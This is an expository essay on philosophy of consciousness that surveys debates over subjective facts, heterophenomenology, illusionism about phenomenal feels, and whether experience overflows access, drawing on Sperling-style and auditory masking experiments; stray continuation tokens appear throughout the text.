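Kit Fine (2005), in *Tense and Reality*, asks whether reality itself is first-personal or whether people only describe an impersonal reality from a first-personal point of view. He doesn't commit to the first answer, but he thinks anyone who does should not suppose that the facts are arranged around one particular person, which he finds "quite bizarre". Conitzer (2020) reports Fine's two alternatives. Reality might be relative to a standpoint, so that there is no single way things are, or, as Fine prefers, it might be *fragmented*. To take an example about time from a review of *Modality and Tense*, the book that contains Fine's essay, a fragmented reality includes both the fact that someone is currently standing and the fact that he is currently sitting. The fragments are each coherent but don't form a coherent whole.

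Lipman leans towards something like fragmentation, though his argument doesn't require it. He mentions two other ways to avoid the contradiction about the tomato. One is to say that only appearances carry over from a subject's standpoint to the world at large. The tomato's appearing red to one person, or grey to another, then adds an appearance to the world, while its failing to appear red adds nothing. The other is to deny that when something doesn't hold relative to a subject, its opposite must. The tomato's appearing red would then be missing from the neighbour's standpoint, but nothing there would contradict it. Both proposals are less demanding than accepting an incoherent reality, but unfortunately he develops neither here.

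The remaining claim is that there is one world, which List (2022) tentatively rejects in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*. He represents each subject's world as a pair ⟨w, π⟩. *w* is the third-personal world that everyone shares, including all the brains, bodies and tomatoes. *π* is a "locus of subjectivity", which is whatever has to be added to settle every first-personal fact. It must include more than a location, because where someone is standing doesn't settle what she feels. Lucy and her neighbour have the same *w* and a different *π*. Both worlds are real, but each person's own world is the only one present for them. List compares this with David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real although only one is actual. He admits that his theory is counterintuitive and doesn't claim to have fully defended it.

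On List's theory, the woman's burn is no less real than anyone else's, which is an advantage over Hare's theory and perhaps over Merlo's. But a complete catalogue of his worlds, listing what holds in each and for whom each is present, would be the same from every perspective. It would consist of statements of the form "there is a perspective from which this is true", which he told the referee were not first-personal. He can reply that the first-personal facts hold outright inside each world, but someone who thinks ordinary relational facts are enough will then ask what "inside" adds.

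### Perspective as a feature of representations

Most philosophers of mind reject the first of List's four claims, often without saying so. They think points of view belong to thoughts, sentences and pictures, and the world these represent has none. List puts standard dualists in this group along with physicalists, because both describe a single world that contains everyone's experiences.

The most direct argument for this position is that "subjective fact" contradicts itself, because what is subjective reflects a particular point of view, while a fact reflects how reality is in itself. Merlo attributes this argument to A. W. Moore's *Points of View* (1997) and replies that the same reasoning would rule out temporary facts. It can be a fact that it is raining, for example, and stop being a fact when the rain stops. If a fact needn't hold at every time, it is hard to see why the meaning of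 "fact" should require it to hold from every point of view.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that there are any subjective facts. Some philosophers deny temporary facts too. They hold that "it is raining", said at noon, is true just because there is rain at noon, and that the rain at noon is a permanent fact. Lipman describes a parallel view about subjects, for which he also cites Moore. On this view, a thought's content can be perspectival even though what makes it true is not. "Liquorice is tasty", thought by someone who likes it, is true because liquorice is tasty to that person. People who think this way about time will not find the sunflower example persuasive. They will say that the flower is straight at noon on Monday and bent at noon on Tuesday, and that there is no further fact about its shape.

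A defender of this position still has to explain what it is for a thought to have a perspective. Mandik (2001), in *Mental representation and the subjectivity of consciousness*, starts with pictures. Two photographs of one face, from the front and in profile, embody different points of view, and anyone can tell from them roughly where the camera was. They differ because each represents both the face and how it was related to the camera. The point of view can be vague, as in a map of Chicago that shows the city from above without specifying which skyscraper the viewer is hovering over.

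Mandik thinks that many mental representations have perspective in this sense, because they represent how things are related to the creature that has them. He cites an experiment in which rats learned to swim to a platform and then had to find it when milky water hid it. Rats with damage to the hippocampal system found it when they started from the usual place. From a new starting place, they took far longer than healthy rats and sometimes never reached it. A common explanation is that the damaged rats could represent where the platform was in relation to themselves but not where it was in the tank.

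Perspective need not be spatial. If a person holds one hand in ice and the other in hot water, then puts both into a tepid bucket, the water feels hot to the first hand and cool to the second. Mandik suggests that such sensations represent something more like *too cold for me*, a relation between the water and the person's body, than a temperature. If the water is too cold for that person, that fact holds from everyone's standpoint.

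Mandik does call some facts subjective, but in a different sense from Lipman. He suggests that certain physical properties interact with very little except particular sense organs, so that only a creature with those organs can represent them. On this view, Mary could not have learnt these facts from her books, and so she never knew all the physical facts. Mandik borrows an analogy from Dennett, in which spies tear a Jell-O box in two. The torn edge is so intricate that the only practical way to identify one half is to fit it to the other. But this analogy is too weak for his purpose, because someone with a good scanner could record the edge in numbers, so the restriction depends only on what tools people have. He gives no example of a physical property that only a sense organ could ever detect, and if red experiences are states of the brain, neuroscientists already detect them with instruments.

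McGinn, in *Can There Be Subjective Facts?*, thinks the phrase "subjective facts" involves a category mistake even in Mandik's sense, because only ways of conceiving facts are subjective or objective, not the facts themselves. He grants that there is something it is like to see red and that people can conceive of it only by drawing on their own experience. This limit might exist because the nature of the experience rules out any other way of conceiving it, or because human minds can't form the right concepts. People tend to assume the first explanation, but McGinn argues for the second on the ground that the nature of reality can't depend on who is looking at it. He concludes that there must be some way of conceiving bat experience that does not require being like a bat, though perhaps only creatures very different from humans could use it. He mentions descriptions of structure as one possible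 form.

### What Lipman says in reply

Lipman sees a tension in the view of people who locate perspective in representations. They say that there is no such fact as *p*, only the fact that *p* holds relative to somebody. Many of them also say that nobody can fully understand an experience without representing what it is like, which on his account means representing *p*. He compares this to saying that there is no such fact as Lucy's being taller, because she can only be taller *than* someone, while insisting that nobody can understand some things without representing that Lucy is taller.

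One response is to deny that full understanding requires representing what an experience is like. Lipman considers this fair for anyone who doubts that experiences have a felt character at all, though he finds that doubt deeply implausible. Another response is to accept that experiences have a felt character but treat it as a property like any other, to which people happen to have limited access. Lipman thinks this wrongly separates an experience's felt character from the perspective of the person who has it, because he finds that he cannot think about what his experience is like without thinking of it from that perspective.

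The comparison with "taller" is less damaging than it looks. Nobody can say whether "Lucy is taller" is true until they hear whom she is taller than, but a speaker can truly assert "It is raining" without naming a place, even though rain in a particular place makes it true. Someone who had only ever thought of rain by map reference might fail to understand something when told to take an umbrella, but it would not follow that some rain falls nowhere in particular. So a philosopher on Moore's side can agree that understanding Lucy's experience requires thinking *p*, and add that @Lucy(p) is all that makes the thought true. Lipman's objection depends on the assumption that whatever someone must represent to understand a thing is a further fact about it. Physicalists who answer the Mary argument by saying that people can know one fact in two ways reject that assumption.

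The objection also does not apply to Mandik, who agrees that there is a fact to represent and that only some creatures can represent it. He has trouble finding such a fact among the physical facts.

Lipman's only evidence against McGinn is his report that he can't think about what an experience is like except from its subject's perspective. McGinn would expect that report too, so it doesn't favor either view. If human minds can conceive of experience in only one way, every human who tries to conceive of it differently will fail, whatever experiences are like in themselves.

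McGinn's defence has serious drawbacks, however. He has no example of the objective conception that he says must exist, and he derives it from the general principle that reality is never relative to a point of view, which Lipman denies. He also accepts that if people lack this conception, they don't know what consciousness is, even in their own case. The woman with the burnt hand would then not fully grasp what her own pain is like, however long she attended to it.

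## The view that only access, judgement and report need explaining

Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish side against Chalmers and think that only the woman's behaviour, judgements and reports need explaining. Unlike them, Lipman and McGinn take it for granted that her pain feels some way to her and that a theory has to deal with this, though they disagree about what sort of fact the pain is.

Many people find this view unbelievable at first, but it is easier to take seriously after looking at how psychologists already treat people's reports.

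### Recording a report without endorsing it

*Who's On First?* (Dennett, 2003) defends *heterophenomenology*, a method for studying someone else's experience. The investigator records the sounds a person makes, interprets them as statements, and lists what she believes about her experience. The investigator doesn't assume that these beliefs are true, but lets them settle how things seem to her, much as a novel settles what happens in its story. Dennett admits that this neutrality can be creepy. If someone burst into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that the subject believed this and ask what it was like.

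Mental rotation shows how the method applies to a real report. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they found out by turning one of the objects round in their mind's eye. A heterophenomenologist takes the button presses and the words as raw data, interprets the words as expressing a belief that the person rotated a mental image, and then asks why she has that belief.

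One possible answer is that something in her brain works like rotation. Shepard found that the time people took rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, as if practised subjects were turning an image at about 60 degrees a second. This supports her report, at least as a metaphor. Zenon Pylyshyn and others explained the timing differently, and the argument went on for decades. As Dennett points out, subjects always say they are rotating images, so psychologists who simply believed them would have had no reason to run the experiments.

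Joseph Levine objected that a theory must account for experiences themselves, not merely judgements about them. Dennett replies that if someone has experiences she doesn't believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to the investigator, so they add no usable data. If she believes she has experiences that she doesn't have, he says, the belief is what needs explaining. If she has a feeling she can't put into words, he includes her belief that she has an indescribable feeling in the data.

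Peripheral vision is an example of people believing too much about what they see. *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness* answers, passage by passage, a draft in which Dennett observes that most people think they see in detail out to the edges of their visual field. Yet they do badly at identifying a playing card held off to one side. On his view, scientists should therefore ask why people think their peripheral vision is detailed, not how such detailed vision could fail to identify a card.

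Harnad considers all this beside the point. Even if people are always right about what they feel, he would still want to know how and why they feel anything. As his objection shows, Dennett's reply to Levine covers only the cases where belief and experience fail to match. When the woman correctly believes that her hand hurts, explaining her belief explains the hurting only if the hurting is nothing more than the belief and the processes behind it. Chalmers would also reject the first half of the reply, because he thinks people are acquainted with experiences they have formed no beliefs about.

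### What Chalmers counts as data

Chalmers wants a science of consciousness to explain both third-person data, about behaviour and the brain, and first-person data, about experience. People gather first-person data by attending to their own experiences and by accepting what others report about theirs. He thinks a psychologist should treat a report of pain as good evidence of pain unless there is some reason to distrust it, just as a physicist treats a colleague's measurement.

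Chalmers argues that third-person data can't explain first-person data, because third-person data describe the structure of physical systems and how it changes over time, and facts of this kind explain only more facts of the same kind. They could explain how a brain tells red from green, or how it produces the word "red". Chalmers says that someone who knew all this could still ask why any experience accompanies it. Dennett would dispute this last step, because he thinks a theory that explained everything people believe about their experience would have answered the question.

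Max Velmans's *Heterophenomenology Versus Critical Phenomenology* presents a policy similar to Chalmers's on how psychologists should use what people say about their experience, as a rival to Dennett's. Dennett challenged Velmans and Chalmers to describe one experiment that their approach would license and his would forbid. Chalmers conceded that there isn't one, because whenever he uses a report as a guide to an experience, Dennett can use the same report as evidence of a belief. Chalmers says that he and Dennett differ in how they interpret the results, and he thinks most scientists in the field interpret them his way. Researchers on unconscious perception, for example, argue about whether verbal reports or forced guesses are the better guide to what a person consciously perceives. Chalmers suspected that Dennett would see little content in such arguments.

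Dennett denies this, and uses masked priming to explain why. An experimenter flashes a word, quickly covers it with a blank or patterned rectangle, and then asks the subject to complete a word beginning "fri". People exposed to "cold" are more likely to answer "frigid", and people exposed to "scared" are more likely to answer "fright". Both groups sincerely say that they saw no earlier word. They can't tell whether they were conscious of it for an instant and the mask made them forget, or whether their brains extracted its meaning unconsciously.

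Dennett thinks scientists could find out whether subjects saw a masked word and then forgot it. Suppose they had a well-supported theory of which discriminations require consciousness, and the masked word turned out to involve one that people otherwise make only consciously. The scientists would then have a fairly good reason to conclude that the subjects had seen the word and forgotten it, and the subjects would learn this about themselves from the theory.

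Chalmers could accept that evidence too. He agrees that people make mistakes about their experiences and that scientists can use third-person data to check them. But he would say the theory had revealed an experience that still needs explaining. Dennett thinks that until such a theory exists, nobody will know what they mean by "the experiences themselves", as distinct from what people take their experiences to be.

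It is therefore hard to see what finding would settle the matter between them. Dennett asks his critics for a phenomenon that his method cannot register, or for experimental proof that ordinary scientific theories fail to capture something about consciousness. Chalmers agrees that no experiment separates the two approaches, and he thinks each person knows that experience exists before doing any experiments. A complete explanation of everybody's reports would not satisfy him either. Harnad seems more open to persuasion. He says people stopped believing that the sun goes round the earth because somebody explained what was actually happening, and he is ready to revise his beliefs about feelings if someone does the same for them. Hutto rejects the choice between the two approaches, arguing that nobody can characterise the data in purely first-personal or purely third-personal terms.

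Heterophenomenology is hard to fault as a rule for running experiments. But Dennett describes it as a way of cataloguing what a theory must explain, and says it is compatible with a wide range of theories. A dualist could follow it and conclude that people believe they have non-physical feelings because they do have them. Anyone who wants to show that there is no feeling beyond the beliefs needs to explain why the beliefs are false.

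### Frankish on the illusion of feeling

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, argues that such an explanation is worth looking for. If someone appeared to move objects by thought alone, he notes, scientists could accept the power as real and revise physics, accept it as real and try to explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or suspect a trick and try to work out how it was done. Frankish recommends the third approach for phenomenal consciousness.

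Frankish denies that experiences have *phenomenal properties*, meaning qualitative feels, physical or non-physical, that determine what it is like to have them. But he accepts that the pain of the woman's burn is a real state of her nervous system. It carries information about her hand, holds her attention and makes her desperate for it to stop. Her introspection of this state is partial and distorted, so a complicated set of physical features strikes her as one simple, hot, sharp feel. Frankish calls a physical property that people typically misrepresent in this way *quasi-phenomenal*.

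He borrows an illustration from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built an ungainly, wooden-looking structure that appears to be a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle. Humphrey suggests that a brain state might likewise look unremarkable from every perspective except introspection.

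Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls *weak illusionism*. They accept that feels are real, and say that people are wrong only in thinking of them as private, indescribable and independent of everything else. Frankish doubts that this view is stable. He can't see what would be left of a feel without those features, apart from a physical state that people are disposed to describe as a feel, which is all that he himself accepts.

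Illusionists replace the problem of how the brain produces feels with what Frankish calls the *illusion problem*, which is to explain why people are so convinced that they have feels. They can't explain this conviction by appealing to a feel in the introspective state, because that would bring back what they deny. They have to explain it by brain processes and their effects, which is why they rely so heavily on judgement.

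Frankish has two main arguments for preferring this problem. He takes the first from Chalmers, who acknowledges its force without accepting its conclusion. If people's belief in something can be fully explained without the thing itself, as with UFOs, that is a reason to discount the belief. Many opponents of physicalism agree that a zombie would insist it was conscious, and for the same physical reasons that people do. So if feels are non-physical, people would believe in them whether or not they existed. The argument is strong against dualists who accept this about zombies, but it doesn't apply to physicalists who think the feel of the burn is one of the physical causes of the woman's belief.

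His second argument applies to them as well. When something resists physical explanation, or shows up only from one perspective, the simplest hypothesis is usually that it is an illusion. He says people can be aware of their feels only by representing them, and cannot check by introspection whether those representations are accurate. The comparison with psychokinesis is weaker here than it looks, because investigators who expose a psychic can show how the trick works, and nobody has yet done that for pain. Frankish acknowledges that he is arguing for a research programme and has no detailed theory to offer.

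The most basic objection is that he denies a datum. He answers that all observations can be revised, including observations of one's own mind. To rule out revision, realists would need access that excludes error. No causal process could provide that, so he thinks they must appeal to something like Chalmers's acquaintance. But thoughts and words depend on representations that can be wrong, so even if acquaintance gave someone certainty, what she thought or said could still be mistaken.

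This is a good argument against treating experience as a datum that nothing could overturn, but realists may not need that strong a claim. In his account of the science, Chalmers compares trust in people's reports to physicists' trust in perception, a background assumption they can't test directly. Physicists' observations still count as data even though they are fallible. Realists who took this line would have to accept that a good enough illusionist theory might change their minds, but illusionists would still have to produce such a theory.

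### How much depends on the definition

Realists often doubt that illusionists mean what they say. Martine Nida-Rümelin, for example, thinks that illusionists are under the illusion that they deny phenomenal consciousness. In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) tries to explain how sensible philosophers could disagree so radically. He considers the ways philosophers introduce the term "phenomenal consciousness" and asks, for each, whether anyone could reasonably doubt that something fits it.

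Niikawa begins with "something it is like", using Stoljar's analysis, on which a headache is phenomenally conscious if there is some way a person feels in virtue of having it. Niikawa notes that he feels nothing when a hair naturally falls out, but certainly feels something when he has a headache. He thinks illusionists would agree. They could also agree that he can attend to the feeling and name it, and that it *seems* different from anything physical or functional.

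The existence of phenomenal consciousness can reasonably be doubted if the definition requires that the feeling really *is* different from anything physical or functional. Physicalists have an obvious reason to deny that anything fits that definition. Its existence can also be doubted if the definition requires feelings to be indescribable or radically private, but many realists reject those descriptions anyway. Niikawa concludes that the dispute is fundamentally about words, because illusionists define phenomenal consciousness as different from anything physical and their opponents don't.

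This partly explains why the disagreement is so strong, since illusionism is easy to believe if it means only that no feelings are non-physical, but very hard if it means that headaches don't feel like anything. But Niikawa's diagnosis doesn't quite fit Frankish, who explicitly rejects physical feels too. Frankish and his critics can both say "I feel something when I have a headache" and still disagree about what makes it true. For Frankish, it is enough that the person is in a certain bodily state, reacts to it and represents it to herself. His critics think a creature could do all that without feeling anything.

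Frankish complains that weak illusionists can't say what is left of a feel after they have removed its privacy and other special properties. But if nobody can say what is left, it is also unclear what Frankish himself is denying when he says that experiences lack it.

### Whether seeming to feel is already feeling

A stick in water can look bent without being bent. Searle thinks nothing similar can happen with consciousness, because there "the existence of the appearance is the reality". If it seems to the woman that she is in pain, she is having a painful experience, and calling the experience an illusion only renames it.

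Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. If it seems to someone that she is in pain, this might mean that she has an introspective experience with the same feel as a pain, in which case the objection is trivially correct. But illusionists mean that she represents herself as having a feel, which she can do without having one. Introspection might produce this representation, or it might directly dispose her to judge that she is in pain. People often use "seems" with this second meaning. It can seem to a chess player that she is losing without her having any special feeling of losing.

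Another form of the objection starts from the fact that "it seems green to me" is already a cautious claim. Someone who isn't sure that a patch is green can say instead that it seems green, but it makes little sense to be more cautious still and say that it seems to seem green. Frankish agrees that people have no everyday procedure for correcting such reports, but he doesn't think this makes them experts on their inner lives. Following Dennett, he compares their authority to a storyteller's authority over a story.

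These replies show that Searle's objection does not refute illusionism, since it assumes that seeming to have a feel requires having one. They don't yet make illusionism believable. Suppose the woman's hand were completely numb. When she saw the blisters, she might be strongly disposed to judge that it hurt, but she would be wrong. Being in pain must therefore involve more than a disposition to judge. Frankish agrees, and says the illusion depends on a complex array of sensory states and on the thoughts, urges and emotions they set off. If the numb woman had all of those too, and ordinary introspective access to them, it would be much harder to insist that she was not in pain. Realists will say that she would then be in pain because the feeling had come back.

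Kammerer argues that a satisfying illusionist theory must also explain why illusionism itself is so hard to accept, and calls this the *illusion meta-problem*. People who learn how an optical illusion works readily accept that it misled them, even though it still looks the same, but hardly anyone can do this with consciousness. Frankish suggests that evolution may have built the illusion into people because it was useful to them. This might explain why the illusion persists, but not why people find it hard even to entertain the idea that it is one.

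In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia accepts that consciousness is an illusion if physicalism is true. But he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks that physicalism and illusionism together leave people's judgements about consciousness with no rational basis. Frankish could agree about judgements that attribute feels, since he thinks those are false. He would then have to show that this doesn't also undermine the observations on which people base their physical picture of the world, as Tartaglia says it does.

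In *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, a manuscript from August 2024, Tom Clark argues against the illusionist view that the feel of an experience is only something people mistakenly believe in. A person thinking about unicorns has to do so in some format, such as silent speech or a mental picture. If she pictures a red one, Clark says, the redness is part of the picture and not another belief. He challenges illusionists to say what the format could be if it isn't made of qualities.

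Clark is right that thoughts need a format, but the format needn't have the qualities it represents. A novelist can describe a red unicorn in black ink, and patterns of activity in the brain might represent red without being red or feeling reddish. Clark rules this out because people find no other format when they consult their experience, but illusionists deny that introspection is that reliable.

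Clark has a better argument when he turns to Frankish's more recent *reactivity schema* theory. On this theory, the brain builds a greatly simplified model of its own reactions to a stimulus and makes the model available for thought and speech. Clark quotes Frankish as saying in a talk that the model presents an experience as "a pure feel". Clark argues that once Frankish grants this, he needs to reject only the further judgement that the feel is non-physical. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange between the two, Frankish answers that qualities are real only in the sense that ghosts are, as objects of people's attitudes. A model can present a feel that doesn't exist, just as a story can present a ghost. But reading about a frightened character doesn't frighten us in quite the way the character is supposed to be frightened, and Frankish still has to explain why being presented with a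 feel of pain should be as bad as pain.

### What illusionists can still call subjective

Frankish distinguishes two things people might mean by saying that it is like something to be them. *Introspective subjectivity* is the awareness people have of their experiences because their brains represent those experiences. *Intrinsic subjectivity* would be an inner dimension that a creature had simply by being what it was, whether or not it represented anything to itself. Frankish accepts that people have introspective subjectivity, but suspects that intrinsic subjectivity is a fiction it creates.

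He can therefore say that there is something it is like for the woman to be burnt, if this means that she represents the burn to herself. In that sense there is also something it is like to be a zombie, because a zombie would have the same introspective mechanisms. He rejects Block's felt reading, on which the pain could hurt even if she did not monitor it.

Illusionists can keep most of the epistemic reading of "subjective". The woman learns about her burn in a way the nurse can't, and something like Lycan's internal scanner would explain how. Dennett gives her "total, dictatorial authority" over how things seem to her. But neither he nor Frankish gives her authority over what is actually going on in her, and Frankish rejects acquaintance altogether.

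Frankish keeps a reduced version of the "for" in "something it is like for her". He says that an experience is like something for a creature in the same way that an external object is, because the creature represents it. Rosenthal and Kriegel say something similar, but they use it to explain a feature of experience that they think is real. For Frankish, the audience for the illusion is the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system, rather than an inner self. He thinks many unintelligent subsystems share the work of reacting to the illusion.

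Lipman's perspectival facts are harder for an illusionist to accept, because he ties them to how experience seems to its subject and takes that appearance at face value. If the woman's pain is a physical process with no feel, it is "completely objective, just like a chair or table", in the words of *Are Feels Real?*, and other people could in principle observe it. She would still have her own position in the world. In *Killing the Observer* (2005), Tom Clark denies that people observe their own experiences or learn private facts by having them, but he accepts that each person has a unique perspective on the world and a unique connection to one body. An illusionist can say the same about the woman, since her burn is on the hand that only she can move directly, and she can use "I" to say whose hand it is.

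## Can there be feeling without access?

Block, whose felt reading Frankish rejects, thinks that people can feel things to which they have no access. In one of his examples, a man deep in conversation realises at noon that a deafening pneumatic drill has been running in the street outside for some time. On Block's account, the man heard the drill all along but gained access to the noise only at noon. His realisation is about the noise. If it were about his own hearing, Block would call it monitoring.

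The example relies on introspection, which Block treats as a starting point but not the final authority. Other descriptions also fit. Perhaps the man's brain registered the drill without his hearing it, and when he did hear it, he knew from a stored trace that it was not new. Or perhaps he had access to the noise from the start. Block's definition requires only that a content be poised for use, and if a friend had asked the man whether it was noisy, he might have said yes at once. *Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary on Block's original paper, denied that the drill or any of his other cases shows feeling or access occurring without the other.

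### The methodological puzzle

Asking the man about the drill before noon would have drawn his attention to it, so his answer would have been evidence of access as much as of experience. Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, calls this general difficulty the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. Researchers have to start with cases in which people are clearly conscious of something or clearly not, and they identify those cases by what people say and do. But Phillips (2018) points out in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* that the same words and actions are also evidence of access. In each of these cases, the person therefore seems to have both experience and access, or neither.

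Brain scans do not settle whether there can be feeling without access. Block describes a patient, G.K., whose brain injury prevents him from attending to things on his left when there is something on his right. In that situation he would deny seeing a face on his left, yet an area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. G.K. may have had an experience of a face without knowing it. Or the activity may be only part of what such an experience requires, and the missing part may be whatever makes an experience reportable. His denial doesn't show which explanation is right, because he would deny seeing a face in either case.

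Chemists can study the water they can reach and draw conclusions about water too far away to observe, because nobody thinks that people's access to water is part of what water is. Block and his critics, however, disagree about whether access is part of what experience is. Their disagreement is about what experience consists of, not what causes it. Experience might depend on access without including it, just as bananas need light to grow but are not made of light.

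Block's solution is to look for the theory that best explains all the evidence, including evidence about the brain, rather than treat reports as the only test. In 2012 he bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether experience requires access. Phillips reviewed their attempts in 2018 and concluded that nobody knew the answer, or even how to find it.

Phillips examined what he calls the access hypothesis, the claim that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available for a wide range of tasks, such as reporting, reasoning and acting. Content is directly available if the person can use it without processing it further. Content she could use only after a prompt would not qualify.

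### Seeing more letters than one can name

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people a grid of characters, for example three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They said they had seen all or almost all of the characters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a high, intermediate or low tone just after the grid vanished, to indicate the top, middle or bottom row. People could now name all or almost all of the characters in that row. They had not known which row it would be, so for a moment they must have kept information about nearly the whole grid. The results were the same whether the grid stayed up for 15 milliseconds or 500.

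Block accepts these people's reports. He thinks they experienced the specific shape of nearly every character, and that the limit came afterwards, in working memory, which can hold about four items for report and comparison. He says that experience "overflows" access. At first he thought the experiment directly showed that people have experiences they cannot access. By 2007 he had dropped that argument, since a person who hears the right tone can access any of the characters. He argued instead that experience has a larger capacity than working memory, so the two must depend on at least partly different machinery.

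In *Access to Phenomenality*, a commentary on Block's 2007 paper, Balog separates access to the content of an experience from access to its feel. She accepts that experience does not require access to content, but suggests that a different hypothesis about access to the feel might still be true. Her distinction fits Sperling's subjects, who could not say what most of the characters were but could say straight away that they had seen a full grid.

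Rogier Landman and colleagues found a similar effect that lasted longer. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second display in which a line pointed to one rectangle. People had to say whether that rectangle had changed its orientation. After correcting for guessing, the researchers estimated that people could keep track of about four rectangles. When the line appeared with the first display instead, the estimate rose to almost eight. When it appeared during the blank, as much as 1.5 seconds after the first display had gone, the estimate was still six or seven.

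Sligte and colleagues gave people a lot of practice, showed them as many as 32 figures, and found that some of this information lasted up to four seconds. People retained nearly all 32 black-and-white figures if the cue came immediately, about 16 if it came late in the blank, and a little over four once the second display had appeared. A flash of light just after the first display removed the advantage of black-and-white figures over red and grey ones. A flash a second later had no effect, but a patterned image at that point reduced retention to the level of working memory. Block infers that the earliest part of the effect comes from the eye and the rest from the brain's visual areas.

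### Information people keep and information they experience

Phillips answers arguments like Block's by accepting the experimenters' claims about how much information people retain, then asking why anyone should think all of it was conscious.

Several other accounts fit the same results. Cohen and Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, hold that people store the items unconsciously until the cue draws attention to them. Phillips suggests that people may never become conscious of those items. The cued rectangle in the second display might just look familiar or unfamiliar, because the brain has already processed something in that position, and this would be enough for the person to say whether it had changed. This explanation is harder to believe for a version with pictures of everyday objects, in which people who detected a change did better than chance at picking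 the original object out of four. Phillips replies that the original might have felt the most familiar of the four.

The cue might also change what people experience, even though it arrives after the display has gone. Sergent and colleagues gave people cues up to 400 milliseconds late and found that the cues mainly reduced the number of trials on which people said they had seen no target. The researchers concluded that late attention can make someone conscious of a thing they would otherwise have missed. If the cue had only improved people's memory of targets they had already seen, it should have made faint targets seem clearer rather than reducing how often people reported seeing nothing. Phillips thinks Block's side can answer this too, because if people store a memory of the target either completely or not at all, someone who saw it but failed to store it will also say that they saw nothing.

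Kouider and colleagues propose that people can have *partial awareness*, which *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* describes as access to some features of a thing but not others. Sperling's subjects might have experienced a full grid of letter-like marks but the exact shapes of only a few. If so, they were right to say they saw all the characters, provided they did not mean that they saw each one distinctly.

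Bronfman and colleagues tested something close to this with coloured letters. While recalling the letters in one row, people could also judge, better than chance, how varied the colours were in the other rows, and their recall did not seem to suffer. Bronfman and colleagues argued that people must have been conscious of the individual colours to do this. Ward and colleagues answered with two experiments. In one, they asked people whether they had no sense of colour, a vague sense of it, a clear sense of colour but not of each letter's colour, or a clear sense of each letter's colour. Most people chose one of the two middle answers. In the other, they shuffled the colours of the uncued letters on half the trials. People completely failed to notice, although they judged the variety as well as ever.

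Phillips does not think Ward's results favour either side, although they look like good evidence for partial awareness and he had already made a similar objection to Bronfman's argument. Bronfman and colleagues had themselves suggested that people do not store the individual colours in working memory. Someone who experienced every colour but stored none of them could not report them later or compare them with new ones.

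Vandenbroucke and colleagues asked subjects how confident they were in their answers, assuming that people who can tell when they are right are probably not relying on unconscious information. The subjects retained about ten rectangles when the cue came one second into the blank, and just under six when it came after the second display had appeared. Their confidence matched their accuracy about equally well in both conditions. Phillips objects that the subjects rated their confidence only about the cued rectangle, after the cue had moved it into a more stable form of memory. Their ratings do not show what they knew about the other rectangles.

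If people did not see all the items, we need to explain why they were so sure they did. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache hold that information becomes conscious when it enters a *global workspace*, which makes it available for reporting, reasoning and remembering. Other information is connected to the workspace but enters it only if the person attends to it. On this view, Sperling's subjects make the refrigerator-light mistake about seeing. They can see whichever letter they attend to, so they think they are already seeing all of them.

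Block replies that people say they see all the letters even when nobody has asked them to name any. He doubts that the impression goes away in scientists who consider it an illusion, whereas people can usually overcome mistakes in reasoning once they understand them. He also cites an experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues, who showed people a grid of 25 squares with dots in all but one, presented in two batches of 12 with a pause between them. People's success at finding the empty square matched almost exactly how much the two batches looked to them like a single grid. This is a reason to trust people's reports of how complete a display looks. It does not show experience without access, because anyone who can point to the empty square has used what they saw.

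Proving that experience is rich would not by itself refute the access hypothesis. Peter Carruthers argues that while a scene is still in view, information about it can reach many of the mind's systems at once without passing through working memory, which has limited capacity, so access could be as rich as experience. According to *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, Morten Overgaard thinks that no existing data demonstrate overflow. He considers overflow possible if access means working memory or attention, but very hard to show.

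### A hiss that people noticed when it stopped

Sperling's and Landman's subjects never denied seeing the display. In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) looked for people who would deny hearing a sound while it was playing but later say they had heard it. They modelled their experiment on the hum of a refrigerator, which people may notice only when it stops.

In each of 48 trials, participants heard a mixture of two recognisable sounds, such as cats or a telephone, and a tone. Two thirds of the trials also included one of six soft hisses. The experimenters asked questions such as "do you hear cats?" while turning the sounds off one by one, until only the hiss remained. Then they asked whether the participant heard anything, turned off the hiss and asked whether the participant had noticed a change. Finally, they played two hisses and asked which had been in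 the trial.

The key trials were those in which participants said they heard nothing and then noticed the hiss stop. These made up only 12 per cent of the trials with a hiss, and just 40 of the 103 participants had enough of them to analyse. On these trials, they picked the right hiss about 71 per cent of the time, according to the researchers' statistical model, compared with 82 per cent when they had heard it playing. When they noticed neither the hiss nor its stopping, they did no better than chance. The hiss was equally loud in all these trials, so Amir and colleagues argue that unconscious processing cannot explain why people did better when they noticed it stop.

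Only 20 participants had enough trials of every kind for that comparison, and among them the difference between noticing the end and noticing nothing barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The same hiss may also affect the brain more strongly on some trials than on others, perhaps because attention wanders. A stronger unconscious response might help a person both to notice the end of the hiss and to choose correctly afterwards, even if they had heard nothing until it stopped.

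Amir and colleagues considered whether people had worked out what the hiss was like from hearing it stop. To test this, they played 40 further participants hisses lasting only 30, 40 or 50 milliseconds at the end of a tone. When people said they had heard something, they were at chance with the two shorter hisses and right about 58 per cent of the time with the longest, well below the 71 per cent of the first experiment. So people don't get enough information from the end of a very short hiss. They might get more from the end of a long one, because their hearing has had time to adapt to it, and the researchers themselves recommend investigating this difference.

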